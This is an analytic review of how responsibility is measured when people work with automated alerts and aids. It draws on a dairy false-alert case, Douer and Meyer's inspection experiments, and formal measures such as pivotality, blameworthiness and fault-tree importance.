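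The control-room operator defended the operator in the story every time. For the 2,000-shekel loss, he pointed out that the alert came when the container could well have been empty. He also defended the inspection, saying that an operator who really suspects a false alert should make a further check because washing a full container is so expensive.

Of the five employees, the production-line worker judged the wrong washes most harshly. He held control-room operators fully responsible for such mistakes in general, because the mistakes stop production and leave workers like him with extra cleaning and milk to pasteurise again. These consequences give him reason to be annoyed with the control room, and perhaps to want someone there to answer for them, but they don't affect whether the operator could have known that the alert was false.

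The supervisor, the CFO and the quality assurance manager were more lenient about the 2,000-shekel loss than about the 10,000-shekel one. They found the operator's action more logical because so much time had passed since the container was filled. They still held the operator partly responsible because the loss was considerable.

Most of the employees thought the operator was right to carry out the inspection. They reasoned that a false alert would have meant throwing away the milk, and that checking cost fairly little. The quality assurance manager said she always prefers to check if there is any doubt about production, since a minor cost can prevent a major error. The supervisor, the CFO and the production worker nevertheless held the operator responsible for an unnecessary delay.

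### How the ratings compare with the calculation

Of the three losses, only the 750 NIS lost to the inspection delay came from the operator's own judgement. If the dairy had replaced the operator with a wire from the alert to the wash valve, it would still have lost the milk in both wrong washes. It would not have lost the 750 NIS, because the operator's suspicion led to the inspection.

The quality assurance manager's ratings were nearly the opposite. She held the operator fully responsible for the 10,000-shekel loss, which resulted from obeying the alert, but gave the operator little responsibility for the delay. Her ratings make more sense as judgements of conduct. She values checking, so she approves of an operator who checks and blames one who doesn't. The supervisor and the CFO, at least, separated whether the operator acted well from whether the operator caused the delay when they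 judged the inspection. Someone can consistently believe that the operator was right to check and also caused the delay.

The employees' approval of the inspection is harder to reconcile with the calculation. They compare the cost of a check with the cost of spoiled milk, and 750 NIS is much less than 5,040, or the 10,000 in the worst of the stories. But they leave out the chance that a doubted alert is false. Multiplied by that chance, the loss from a wrong wash is about 11 NIS. The quality assurance manager's policy of checking whenever there is doubt would cost about 290,000 NIS a month and save about 4,500.

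The control-room operator made the same comparison, so we can't conclude that he understood the alerts better than his managers did. His low ratings for the two wrong washes agree with the calculated share, but he was just as lenient about the inspection, which was a poor decision by the calculation. Someone who habitually sided with the operator would have given the same three answers.

The managers could defend some of their ratings. They may have been thinking about role responsibility, since starting each wash correctly is the operator's job. They may also know about harms that the calculation leaves out, such as a damaged relationship with a large customer. And the details of the 10,000-shekel incident gave the operator less reason to believe the alert than those of the 2,000-shekel one, so it was reasonable to judge it more severely. The calculated difference is in the same direction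 but trivial. Even with a judgement that contradicts the alert, the operator's expected loss from obeying rises only from 0.14 NIS to 11 NIS.

The calculation shows that even a conscientious operator would not normally have caught the fault. An operator who inspected whenever in doubt would have caused hundreds of delays for each container of milk saved, and the same managers would presumably have objected to those delays.

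### What five answers can support

Each role had only one respondent, so we can't tell whether the CFO's answers are typical of financial officers. The researchers say that readers should treat the statements as anecdotal. They add, fairly, that many workplaces have too few people in each role for a systematic survey, and they present the study as a proof of concept. The study covers a simple alert system and a single type of fault.

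The stories also differ in too many ways. The 2,000-shekel story has both a smaller loss and a more plausible alert than the 10,000-shekel story. Three of the five employees were more lenient about it, and they mentioned both the timing of the alert and the size of the loss when explaining why. Outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time, would make people more lenient after a smaller loss, but a more plausible alert is a good reason for leniency. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed at least two more stories, one with a large loss after a plausible alert and one with a small loss after an implausible alert. In the 2,000-shekel story, the operator also complied because of tiredness, which some people would hold against the operator and others would count as an excuse.

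The comparison between obeying and inspecting has a similar problem, because the inspection had the smallest loss of the three and the alert was true. The employees might have approved of inspecting because the operator thought independently, or because 750 NIS is not much money. They also heard only stories that end with a loss, whereas an operator who obeys every alert at this dairy makes the right decision about 3,899 times a month. They might have judged the rule of obeying differently if they had seen its whole record.

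Later accounts of the study are firmer. In their 2022 paper, Douer and Meyer write that they "discovered" that managers held control-room operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. Their evidence is the answers of a supervisor, a CFO and a quality assurance manager at one factory. In the original study, the researchers also report a systematic tendency for people to assign more responsibility to others than to themselves, which they compare to the fundamental attribution error. But all five employees judged an operator in a story, and none rated their own conduct, although one had the same job as the operator. A proper test would need both people who had just done the task and people who had watched them do it.

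## Laboratory tests of calculated, actual and perceived responsibility

The dairy study compared a calculation with people's opinions, but it had no record of what operators did when they doubted an alert. In a laboratory, researchers can calculate a person's share of responsibility, measure it from their decisions, and then ask how responsible they felt. Douer and Meyer did this in two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University. In a later experiment, half of the participants did the task and the other half watched.

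### Sixty students on a simulated inspection line

All three experiments used the quality-control task described earlier, in which defective items tend to be longer than sound ones. In the original experiment, 60 students, most of them engineering undergraduates, looked at rectangles of different heights on a screen and accepted or rejected each one. A small square turned red if an automated aid classified the item as defective and green if it classified it as sound. After each decision, the screen showed whether the student was right and how many points the decision had won or lost.

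The researchers set the students' ability by changing how much the heights of sound and defective items overlapped. Half the students had a d′ of 1 and the others had a d′ of 2.3. Each student judged 100 items with a poor aid (d′ of 1) and 100 with a good one (d′ of 2.3). Half the students started with the good aid.

| Inspector | Aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Best possible d′ with the aid | d′ achieved with the aid |
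|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Poor | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong | Poor | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The measured shares are fairly close to the calculated ones except when weak inspectors had the good aid. Their calculated share was 12%, but their measured share was nearly four times that. The result held for this task in two later groups of 30 students in the same situation, whose measured shares were 43% and 49%.

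### Why weak inspectors did worse than the aid alone

The good aid alone has a d′ of 2.3, but the weak inspectors who used it reached only 2.0. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and always clicking the response the colour indicated.

The students adjusted their cutoffs too little in response to the colour. An ideal weak inspector accepts a red item only if it is shorter than a cutoff almost two standard deviations below the midpoint between the average sound item and the average defective one. The inspector rejects a green item only if it is longer than a cutoff almost two standard deviations above that midpoint. These two cutoffs are 3.9 standard deviations apart, but the students' were only about 2.0 apart.

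An inspector who places the cutoffs one standard deviation on either side of the midpoint would overrule the aid on about 10 items in 100, compared with one or two for the ideal inspector, and would be wrong on about six of those ten. This inspector's share would be 47%, almost exactly what Douer and Meyer measured. Weak inspectors also had very little to gain from looking at the rectangles, since even perfect use of them would have raised the proportion of correct decisions only from 87.5% to 87.8%.

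Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their abilities. The cutoffs are consistent with that, since they would suit an inspector whose d′ was about 2 instead of 1. But they would equally suit an inspector who judged their eyesight correctly and believed the aid had a d′ of about 1.2.

The students' own ratings fit neither explanation very well. Students of both abilities recognised that the good aid was better at telling sound items from defective ones, rating it 5.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and the poor aid 3.9. The weak inspectors rated their own ability 4.5, so they seem to have overruled the good aid even though they knew it was better than they were.

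Other features of the experiment may have encouraged this. The researchers had told the students that a factory was thinking of buying one of the aids and that their job was to compare the two, which gave them a reason to keep forming their own opinions. Mistakes also cost the students little, because each received 40 shekels for taking part and a higher score only improved their chances in a draw for another 100.

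### An aid with different priorities

For the second experiment, Douer and Meyer recruited 30 students and gave them all a d′ of 1. Both aids had a d′ of 2.3 but different thresholds. One had the threshold that best suited the students' payoffs. The other was the oversensitive aid from the earlier calculation, which flags most of the sound items and nearly all of the defects.

| Aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Students' rating of their own responsibility (1–7) |
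|---|---|---|---|
| Matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Oversensitive | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The students took on much more of the work with the oversensitive aid, as the model predicts, but they did not do it well. Their d′ with the aid was 1.0, no better than they should have achieved by eye alone.

The students departed from the ideal cutoff mainly on green items. When this aid shows green, the item is sound 99% of the time, and an ideal inspector would almost never reject it. The students rejected green items that were more than about 0.6 standard deviations above the midpoint. This cutoff discards about one green item in seven, and nearly all of those are sound. For red items, which made up about 80% of the total, the students' cutoff was close to the best one.

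### What ratings of one's own responsibility depended on

After working with each aid, the students rated their agreement with three statements: they had used the aid's indications, they had relied on these more than on their own abilities, and they could have done about as well without the aid. Douer and Meyer reversed the scores for the first two and averaged all three, so that a higher number meant more responsibility. In the first experiment, the weak inspectors averaged 4.3 with the poor aid and 2.5 with the good one. The strong inspectors averaged 4.9 and 3.9. The four combinations of inspector and aid ranked in the same order on these ratings as on the measured shares.

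Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the correlation between calculated and measured shares was 0.98, and the correlation between measured shares and ratings was 0.94. Correlations this high can coexist with large errors, because they depend on whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together and not on whether they are equal. The straight line that best fits the six pairs of shares is roughly

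measured share = 37% + 0.58 × calculated share

so a 10-point rise in the calculated share went with a rise of only about 6 points in the measured one. The model predicted well which jobs would involve people more, but it greatly underestimated how much they would intervene in the jobs where they should have done least.

To find out what the ratings depended on, Douer and Meyer used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the second experiment, 94% of the effect of changing the aid on the ratings passed through three variables: the student's opinion of the aid, the student's opinion of their own ability, and the measured share. About three-quarters of that went through the opinion of the aid, and most of the rest went through the measured share. The students' opinion of their own ability had no detectable effect. The results of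 the first experiment were similar, and the opinion of the aid was again the strongest influence.

People's sense of responsibility therefore seems to depend more on how good they think the system is than on how much they actually contribute. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the students gave their opinion of the aid and rated their reliance on it in the same questionnaire, and a general liking for one aid could have affected both answers. The researchers also varied the aid but could not separately vary people's opinion of it.

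The students' opinions of the aids also did not reflect d′. They rated the oversensitive aid 3.6 and the other aid 5.9 for the ability to tell sound items from defective ones, although both had the same d′. They may have been thinking about errors, since the oversensitive aid classified only about 61% of items correctly, compared with 87% for the other.

### Do people hold others more responsible than themselves?

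The claim in the dairy study that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves comes from the original version of Douer and Meyer's laboratory paper. This pattern would help explain why the dairy's managers were so hard on the operator. It resembles the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

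But the students answered different questions about themselves and about other people. For themselves, they reported how much they had relied on the aid. For another person, they judged whether, with this aid, "the human remains responsible for the classification process", which sounds like a question about role responsibility. The same inspector could nearly always follow the light and still be responsible in that sense.

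A finding from the first experiment supports this reading. The students considered a person with limited ability about as responsible as a person with greater ability. This makes more sense if they were thinking about duties than if they were estimating contributions, because poor eyesight doesn't reduce a person's duties. But duties can't fully explain the students' answers, which also depended partly on how useful the aid was. In the second experiment, they rated the other person's responsibility 4.0 with the matching aid and 5.2 with the oversensitive one.

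The scoring could also have created a gap. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. If a student agreed with every statement one point too strongly, their rating of another person would rise by a full point. Their rating of themselves would fall by a third of a point, because two of its three statements are reverse-scored. This would create a gap of 1.3 points without any difference in belief. The actual gaps in the second experiment were 1.7 points with the matching aid and 1.0 with the oversensitive one.

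In a revised version of the paper, Douer and Meyer reach the opposite conclusion, that students rated others much as they rated themselves. They reach it by normalising the two sets of ratings before comparing them. This usually means subtracting each set's own average, which removes the overall difference between self and others that the paper originally reported. The comparison is especially uninformative in the second experiment, where each set has only two averages, one for each aid. If the average rises from one aid to the other in both sets, standardising each set makes the two pairs of averages identical. The abstract of the journal version, which Douer and Meyer published in 2021, does not mention a difference between self and others.

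Neither version can settle the question, which requires asking people the same thing about the same behaviour.

### Thirty pairs of actors and observers

Douer and Meyer's later experiment had 60 engineering undergraduates in 30 pairs. In each pair, one student was randomly chosen as the actor, who did the inspection task. The other was the observer, who sat behind the actor and could see the rectangle, the aid's colour, the actor's choice and the result. All actors had a d′ of 1, and each pair saw both the poor aid and the good one. Then, in separate parts of the laboratory, the actor and the observer filled in identical questionnaires about "the human".

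| | Good aid | Poor aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated share | 12% | 69% | 57 points |
| Measured share | 49% | 81% | 32 points |
| Actors' rating of the actor's responsibility (1–7) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Observers' rating of the actor's responsibility (1–7) | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

When actors and observers answered identical questions, the overall difference between their ratings of the actor's responsibility disappeared. Averaged over the two aids, the actors' rating was 3.5 and the observers' about 3.7, a difference well within the range of chance. The observers distinguished less between the aids. They gave the actor more responsibility with the good aid than the actors gave themselves, and less with the poor one. At the end, both groups were asked which aid the actor had relied on more. On a seven-point scale, the actors' average answer was 6.2 and the observers' was 5.0.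 Douer and Meyer interpret the observers' answer as "only slightly more" reliance on the good aid.

The actors again overruled the good aid too often. Their average responses imply that they did so on about 15 items in 100 and were wrong on about 10 or 11 of those. At the experiment's payoffs, they would have earned about 54 points per 100 items, compared with about 70 if they had always followed the colour.

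### Were the observers wrong?

Douer and Meyer conclude that observers "insufficiently considered system capabilities" when judging the actors. This is plausible relative to the calculated shares, since an ideal actor would have behaved very differently with the two aids and the observers' ratings differed by only 1.1 points. But the actors they watched were students who overruled the good aid far too often, and whose measured shares differed much less between the aids than the calculated ones.

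The difference in perceived responsibility between the aids was 55% as large for observers as for actors. The difference in measured responsibility was 56% of the calculated difference. On this comparison, the observers seem to have described what the actors did, while the actors described something closer to what they should have done.

A different comparison favours the actors. If a rating of 1 means 0% and 7 means 100%, the actors' ratings correspond to 25% and 58%. The difference of 33 points is close to the measured difference of 32, whereas the observers' ratings correspond to 35% and 53%, a difference of only 18. With this conversion, the observers are closer to the measured share for the good aid, and the actors are closer for the poor one. The questionnaire provides no basis for choosing between conversions, so the experiment shows that observers and actors judged differently but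 not which group judged better.

The observers also had a harder job than the actors, who could remember whether they had made up their own minds. Observers could see whether an actor's choice matched the colour but not why. The average responses imply that actors went against the good aid on about 15 items in 100 and against the poor one on about 29. But an actor who ignored both aids would also have gone against the good one less often, on about 36 items compared with 43, because it was right more often. To judge how much an actor relied on an aid, an observer would have to compare the actor's choices with the figures for someone who ignored it, which nobody had given them.

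The order in which observers saw the aids also affected their ratings of how well each aid told sound items from defective ones. Observers rated the first aid they saw about the same whether it was poor (5.0) or good (5.1), whereas actors gave the poor aid 3.7 and the good one 5.3. Once observers had seen both aids and could compare them, they rated the good aid 5.9 and the poor one 3.6, much as the actors did.

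Each of these groups had only about 15 people, but the result may matter for investigations. A manager who reviews an incident often knows only one control system, with no better or worse one to compare it with. Douer and Meyer suggest that such a manager, who is further from the task than an observer in the same room, might make larger errors. Their experiment did not include anyone in that position.

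### When the automation decides and the person supervises

So far the aid has given advice and the person has made the decision. In many plants, the automation acts by itself unless the operator steps in. The original model gives an operator who approves actions and one who vetoes them the same calculated share of responsibility if they have the same information and enough time to use it, as the earlier example showed.

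Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, adapted the model to account for how a system presents the automation's role, and tested it in a signal detection experiment with 400 participants. Participants contributed less to the outcome when the automation made the decisions and they only supervised it than when it advised them. The adapted model generally matched their behaviour.

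The experiment suggests that people who intervene too much when a system advises them may intervene less when they supervise it instead. At the dairy, for example, the wash could start automatically after each "empty" alert unless the operator cancelled it. The operator's best policy would still be to let almost every wash go ahead, but it might be easier to follow. However, people who intervene less will also make fewer of the necessary interventions, so the change could do harm where the automation is poor and the operator's judgment is better.

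A low measured share of responsibility is difficult for investigators to interpret because it may partly reflect how the designers described the operator's job. An operator who lets a bad decision stand may be doing what most people do when a system gives them the role of supervisor.

### Newer experiments and working operators

Some newer experiments have extended these questions to AI systems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people considered the human more of a cause than the AI even when both had performed the same action. They also attributed less causality to the user when the AI's developer was included. Douer and Meyer's questionnaires covered only the human and the aid, so they could not have detected such a shift.

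In another experiment, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 100 people read each of three versions of a story about a legal decision. They held the human reviewer more responsible when the story described the AI as a source of information than when the AI had a larger role. The ResQu model would predict a difference in this direction if a larger role for the AI leaves less for the reviewer to contribute. But the stories changed the AI's function, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

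In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) compared actors with observers among 321 participants and also varied whether the outcome was good or bad. Varying the outcome is useful because Douer and Meyer's students rated the actor after 100 decisions, most of them correct, whereas a manager usually makes the same judgement after one loss.

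None of these three experiments repeats the inspection task with professional plant operators, who might behave differently from students for several reasons. The most important may be how often faults occur. Douer and Meyer made 40% of the items defective to get stable results from a short experiment. When faults are rare, they expect operators to become complacent and rely on the alert system, which would lower the operators' measured share of responsibility. Evidence from the dairy, where false alerts are very rare, hints at this. The control-room operator told Douer and colleagues that operators customarily obeyed the alerts because they were so reliable and so numerous. If he was describing normal practice, operators there don't intervene too much.

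Feedback also differs between the laboratory and the plant. The students learned within seconds whether each decision was right, so after 100 items they had good evidence of how well the aid worked. A plant operator may wait days to find out whether a batch was good, or never find out. Without that evidence, operators might trust a poor system for years, or stop trusting a good one after a single memorable failure.

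The students also worked alone under fixed conditions, whereas operators can consult colleagues and the process may change while they are deciding what to do. Saad and Meyer have since developed a model for decisions in which the relevant quantities change over time, in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*.

Finally, nobody in the laboratory stood to lose a job or a reputation. An operator who expects blame for a wrong wash might check more often than the calculation recommends, while one who expects blame for delays might stop checking even with good reason to doubt an alert. We can't tell how strong either pressure is from students who risked only a slightly smaller chance of winning 100 shekels.

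## Measuring responsibility for a single incident

The inspection experiments averaged each student's behaviour over 100 items, but an investigator usually has one alert and one button press to explain. With a single case nothing varies, so the ResQu formula divides zero by zero. The average responsibility for the job is no substitute, because the operator may have known more than usual that day.

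In their 2023 paper, Douer and Meyer start from the case of UBS, a Swiss bank that lost over two billion dollars to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Its chief executive resigned. Whether anyone should resign over an ignored warning depends on how often such warnings are false and on what else the person knew. Douer and Meyer propose two measures for single events, one for the information behind a decision and one for the decision itself. Both are for events in which a person chose the action. They aren't needed when a car brakes by itself, for example, because the driver contributed nothing.

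### How much of the information came from the operator

The operator's share of the information depends on three estimates of the probability of a fault. One uses only the alert, another uses only what the operator saw or remembered, and the third combines both in the best possible way. If the combined estimate is almost the same as the one from the alert alone, the operator's own knowledge made little difference.

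Douer and Meyer compare the estimates using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. To calculate it, take the entropy of the average of the two distributions, subtract the average of their entropies, and take the square root. The operator's information share is then

D(combined, alert alone) / [D(combined, alert alone) + D(combined, operator alone)]

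In their worked example, 20% of cases are real faults, the alert system has a d′ of 2, and the operator has a d′ of 1.5. An alert sounds, but the operator's own reading is 29 times as likely in a normal case as in a faulty one, so the operator dismisses the alert. The fault turns out to be real. In the table, this example appears alongside one in which a dairy operator gets an "empty" alert but thinks the container is still full.

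| | Example: chance of a fault | Dairy: chance that the container is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Alert alone | 72% | 99.975% |
| Operator's own evidence alone | 1% | 2.7% |
| Both combined | 8% | 99.775% |
| Distance from combined to alert alone | 0.58 | 0.026 |
| Distance from combined to operator alone | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Operator's information share | 79% | 3% |

In the example, the operator has the lower d′ but supplies 79% of the information because this reading was so extreme. An average over the whole job would not show this.

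Unlike the earlier calculation, the dairy column uses the prior probability that the container is empty. According to Douer and colleagues, a container holds milk for about four hours and then takes an hour to clean, so this probability is 20%. The operator's doubt favours "full" by 9:1, which raises the odds that the container is full from 4:1 to 36:1 and leaves a 2.7% chance that it is empty. The alert then outweighs the doubt almost completely. The operator's information share is still about 3% if the 20% is replaced with 5% or 50%. An operator who agreed with the alert would have a share of about 2%, and one with no opinion would have none.

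Investigators can't treat a low information share as proof that the operator was right to obey the alert. The earlier operator had three clues that favoured a full container by 729 to 1. The combined chance that it holds milk is now 15%, so the operator should go and inspect. But the information share is only about 26%, because the combined estimate is still much closer to the alert's.

### How reasonable the action was

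The information share also assumes that the operator combined the evidence perfectly, while an investigator sees only what the operator did. Douer and Meyer's other measure compares the chosen action with the best one available, given everything the operator knew:

reasonableness = e^(expected payoff of the chosen action) / e^(expected payoff of the best action)

The best action scores 1, and worse actions score closer to 0. In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, acting on a false alert loses 10, and missing a real fault loses 20. With an 8% chance of a fault, the expected payoff is −8.4 for acting on the alert and 7.6 for dismissing it. Dismissing the alert therefore scores 1, and acting on it scores e^−16, or about one in nine million. The operator's decision to dismiss the alert was entirely reasonable, even though it lost 20 points, as it will in 8% of such cases.

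At the dairy, obeying is the best action even for an operator in doubt, so pressing the button scores 1. Suppose the operator inspects instead and finds the container empty. The expected loss was about 748 NIS, compared with 11 NIS for obeying, a difference of 737 NIS. How unreasonable that looks depends on the unit of money:

| Unit in which the analyst counts losses | Reasonableness of the inspection |
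|---|---|
| Shekels | about 10^−320 |
| Thousands of shekels | 0.48 |
| Millions of shekels | 0.999 |

The decision is the same in every row, but the formula exponentiates the difference in payoffs, which is a different number in each unit. Douer and Meyer notice that their scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1 and attribute this to the exponential function, but the size of their payoffs also matters. If they had divided every payoff by ten, acting on the alert in their example would have scored 0.20.

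The usual remedy in models of choice is to divide payoffs by a scale factor, which researchers estimate from how sharply people respond to differences in payoff. Nobody has estimated one for the dairy. Until someone does, the difference in expected loss is more informative than the score. For instance, the operator with three clues who pressed the button anyway would have made a fairly small mistake, but with payoffs counted in shekels, that press would have scored practically zero. Obeying would have had an expected loss of 777 NIS and inspecting one of 634 NIS, a difference of 143 NIS.

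### The but-for test and its exceptions

Neither of these measures uses the outcome, but most investigations begin with it and use the but-for test to determine whether the loss would have been avoided if one particular act or failure had not occurred.

The milk would have survived if the operator had not pressed the button, and the operator would not have pressed it if the alert had not sounded. The button press and the alert are therefore both but-for causes of the loss, as are the short circuit and the decision to rely on one sensor. The but-for test only determines whether something was a cause, so it cannot be used to rank them.

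The but-for test also misses some causes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by this test she didn't cause it to break.

They solve this by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If that number is N, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1). In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was decisive and scores 1. In one won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote mattered, so each vote scores 1/6. Suzy's throw scores 1/2, and Billy's scores 0 because his rock never hit the bottle. Douer and Meyer, like psychologists, call this the pivotality of an act.

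For the dairy fault, N is zero for both the false alert and the button press, so both score 1. The score differs from the but-for test only when there are more causes than the outcome needed. Suppose the dairy had two control desks and both operators pressed the button. Either press alone would have lost the milk, so neither passes the but-for test, but each has a pivotality of 1/2. The alert that prompted both presses still scores 1.

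The counting rule can also change the responsibility score. Suppose a timer starts the wash after ten minutes unless someone presses the button first. The only operator presses it, so the timer never acts. Chockler and Halpern count only departures from what happened, and leaving the timer inactive is not a departure, so the press scores 1. In *Audita*, a method for auditing accidents in automated factories and warehouses, Du and Chen (2026) also count the conditions that the analyst has to hold fixed, so the same press scores 1/2.

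Other engineers have begun applying the score to machine failures. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) defines it for equipment that combines software with physical processes, where exact calculation is intractable and analysts have to approximate the score by sampling. A plain count treats a slight adjustment and a complete change as equal, so *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) adds a measure of distance.

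Douer and Meyer think pivotality has limited value for people working with automation. Their first objection is that it takes the actions and the outcome as known, whereas designers need an average over future events. Their second is that people and machines rarely act as complete substitutes or complements. The first objection is weaker after an accident, because an investigator knows what happened. The greater difficulty at the dairy is that every link in the chain was necessary, so every link gets the same score of 1.

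Du and Chen partly address this by adding labels to the score. They flag anyone who merely passes on a command as a "conduit", and they report separately whether the person had a duty, breached it, made a difference and caused harm. The dairy operator would be a conduit who made a difference but breached no duty, if the dairy's rule was to obey alerts. However, their method takes the duties as given, so someone at the dairy would have to decide whether consulting the supervisor was one of them. The method also relies on a record of the messages between people and machines, so it could not clear or implicate a supervisor whose knowledge of the container never entered that record.

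### Blame and the alternatives the operator had

Chockler and Halpern use a firing squad to distinguish responsibility from blame. Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is the responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew beforehand.

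By this definition, the dairy operator's responsibility for the spoiled milk is 1, but the degree of blame is much lower. An operator with no opinion had a 1 in 4,000 chance of ruining a container by pressing the button, so the degree of blame is 0.025%. For an operator in doubt, the chance was 1 in 445, so the blame is about 0.2%, and for the operator with three clues, the blame is 15%.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives. They compare how likely the bad outcome was after the chosen action with how likely it would have been after another one, and make an allowance if the other action was costly:

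blameworthiness = [P(loss after the chosen action) − P(loss after the alternative)] × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

A negative difference counts as zero. The analyst compares the action with every alternative and keeps the highest result. N is a number greater than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. This allowance for cost explains why people don't usually blame someone for not giving up their own life to save another person.

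Obeying the alert despite a doubt raised the chance of a wrong wash by 1 in 445 compared with inspecting. With N set at 1,000 NIS, the extra expected loss of 737 NIS from inspecting would cut the operator's blameworthiness from 0.22% to about 0.06%. This treats the expected loss as the cost of the action, but a fuller model would separate effort and delay from spoiled milk. Phoning the supervisor would have cost less than inspecting, so blameworthiness would be reduced less for an operator who didn't phone, but it still couldn't exceed 0.22%.

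The answer depends on which probabilities the investigator uses. For a drunk driver, or a doctor who hadn't read the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person should have had instead of the person's own. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, also accept that judgements of blame need not follow the agent's own beliefs.

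The managers' case is strongest in the story with the 10,000-shekel loss. The shift supervisor had filled the same container about half an hour earlier and was away from the control room. The supervisor who rated the story held the operator fully responsible because the operator could have called the shift supervisor back to consult. The finance and quality managers also cited the failure to consult. If the operator should have known what the shift supervisor knew, the chance of a wrong wash and the blameworthiness of pressing were both close to 100%.

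But nothing in the story suggests that the operator doubted the alert, so a duty to consult would have to cover alerts that looked normal. That means about 3,900 calls a month to catch one fault. Each call would be worth at most 1.26 NIS to the dairy, which is the expected loss from obeying the alert without consulting anyone. A narrower rule, such as calling whenever someone else filled the container, might be sensible, but the dairy would have had to adopt it before the loss.

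Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use the same kind of comparison to judge a whole system. They consider systems in which an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person, and compare them with a person deciding every case. The difference in error rates, discounted for any savings, gives the blameworthiness of adopting the system. For a particular error, they assign responsibility by rules:

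| Would a person deciding alone have made the error? | Did the AI refer the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism |
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |

Qi and colleagues tested the rules on chest X-rays, using a weaker neural network as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. The simulated doctor was responsible for two of the 158 errors. The other 156 were cases the AI had not referred, including 83 that the simulated doctor would also have got wrong. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and its designers responsible for those 83, because they judge both by the standard a responsible system should meet, even when referral would not have prevented the error.

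A dairy operator relying on memory would have judged this container correctly with a probability of 90%. The error was therefore most likely avoidable, in which case the rules assign responsibility to the sensor and its designers. If the operator would have been wrong anyway, responsibility depends on whether an alert counts as a referral. An alert leaves the decision to the operator but gives no sign that the system is uncertain. Adopting the alerts as a policy deserves no blame, because they are wrong far less often than the operator's memory.

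### The same wash in a fault tree

Engineers at many plants use fault trees to rank causes before anything has gone wrong. A fault tree starts with an unwanted "top event" and works back to the basic events that could produce it. In *Importance of Basic Events*, Haugen and Rausand note that a basic event can be an operator's error as well as a broken part.

In a small fault tree for the dairy, the top event is detergent reaching the milk. This can happen if the system gives a false alert and the operator starts the wash without checking. Both are necessary, so together they form a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. Suppose that a leaking valve can also let detergent in by itself, at an invented rate of once per 20,000 alerts. An operator who follows the best policy never checks, so the top event occurs about three times in 10,000 alerts.

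| Basic event | Probability per alert | Birnbaum importance | Fussell–Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert | 0.00025 | about 1 | 83% |
| Operator starts the wash without checking | 1 | 0.00025 | 83% |
| Valve leaks | 0.00005 | about 1 | 17% |

Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if the basic event occurs, minus the probability of the top event if it doesn't. A false alert makes a wrong wash almost certain, so its importance is almost 1. The operator's failure to check matters only when the alert is false, so its importance is 1 in 4,000. Rausand's *Component Importance* shows that this measure is also the probability that the rest of the system is in a state where the component decides the outcome. For the operator, this is the probability that their choice will be a but-for cause, and it equals the degree of blame for an operator with no opinion.

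Fussell–Vesely importance is the probability that at least one cut set containing the basic event has occurred, given that the top event has. *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) describes it as the measure analysts use most. The false alert and the unchecked wash each have an importance of 83% because they belong to the same cut set. The percentages total more than 100% because both events are present in every loss of that kind.

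The operator's scores on the two measures therefore differ by a factor of more than 3,000, even though both measures use the same tree and probabilities. Haugen and Rausand suggest that Birnbaum's measure may have a weakness, since a basic event's probability doesn't affect its own importance. Here, the operator would score 0.00025 whether he or she checked every container or none. Birnbaum's definition also assumes that the basic events are independent, so a display that relies on the faulty sensor is a problem for this measure, as it is for the calculated share.

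### Why the verdicts differ

The measures that give the operator a high score take the loss as a fact and work backwards. Those that give a low score use only what someone could have known before the wash. For an operator who obeyed despite a doubt, the results are:

| Measure | False alert | Button press |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause | Cause |
| Pivotality | 1 | 1 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | 83% | 83% |
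| Information share | 97% | 3% |
| Blameworthiness, ignoring cost | Does not apply | 0.2% |

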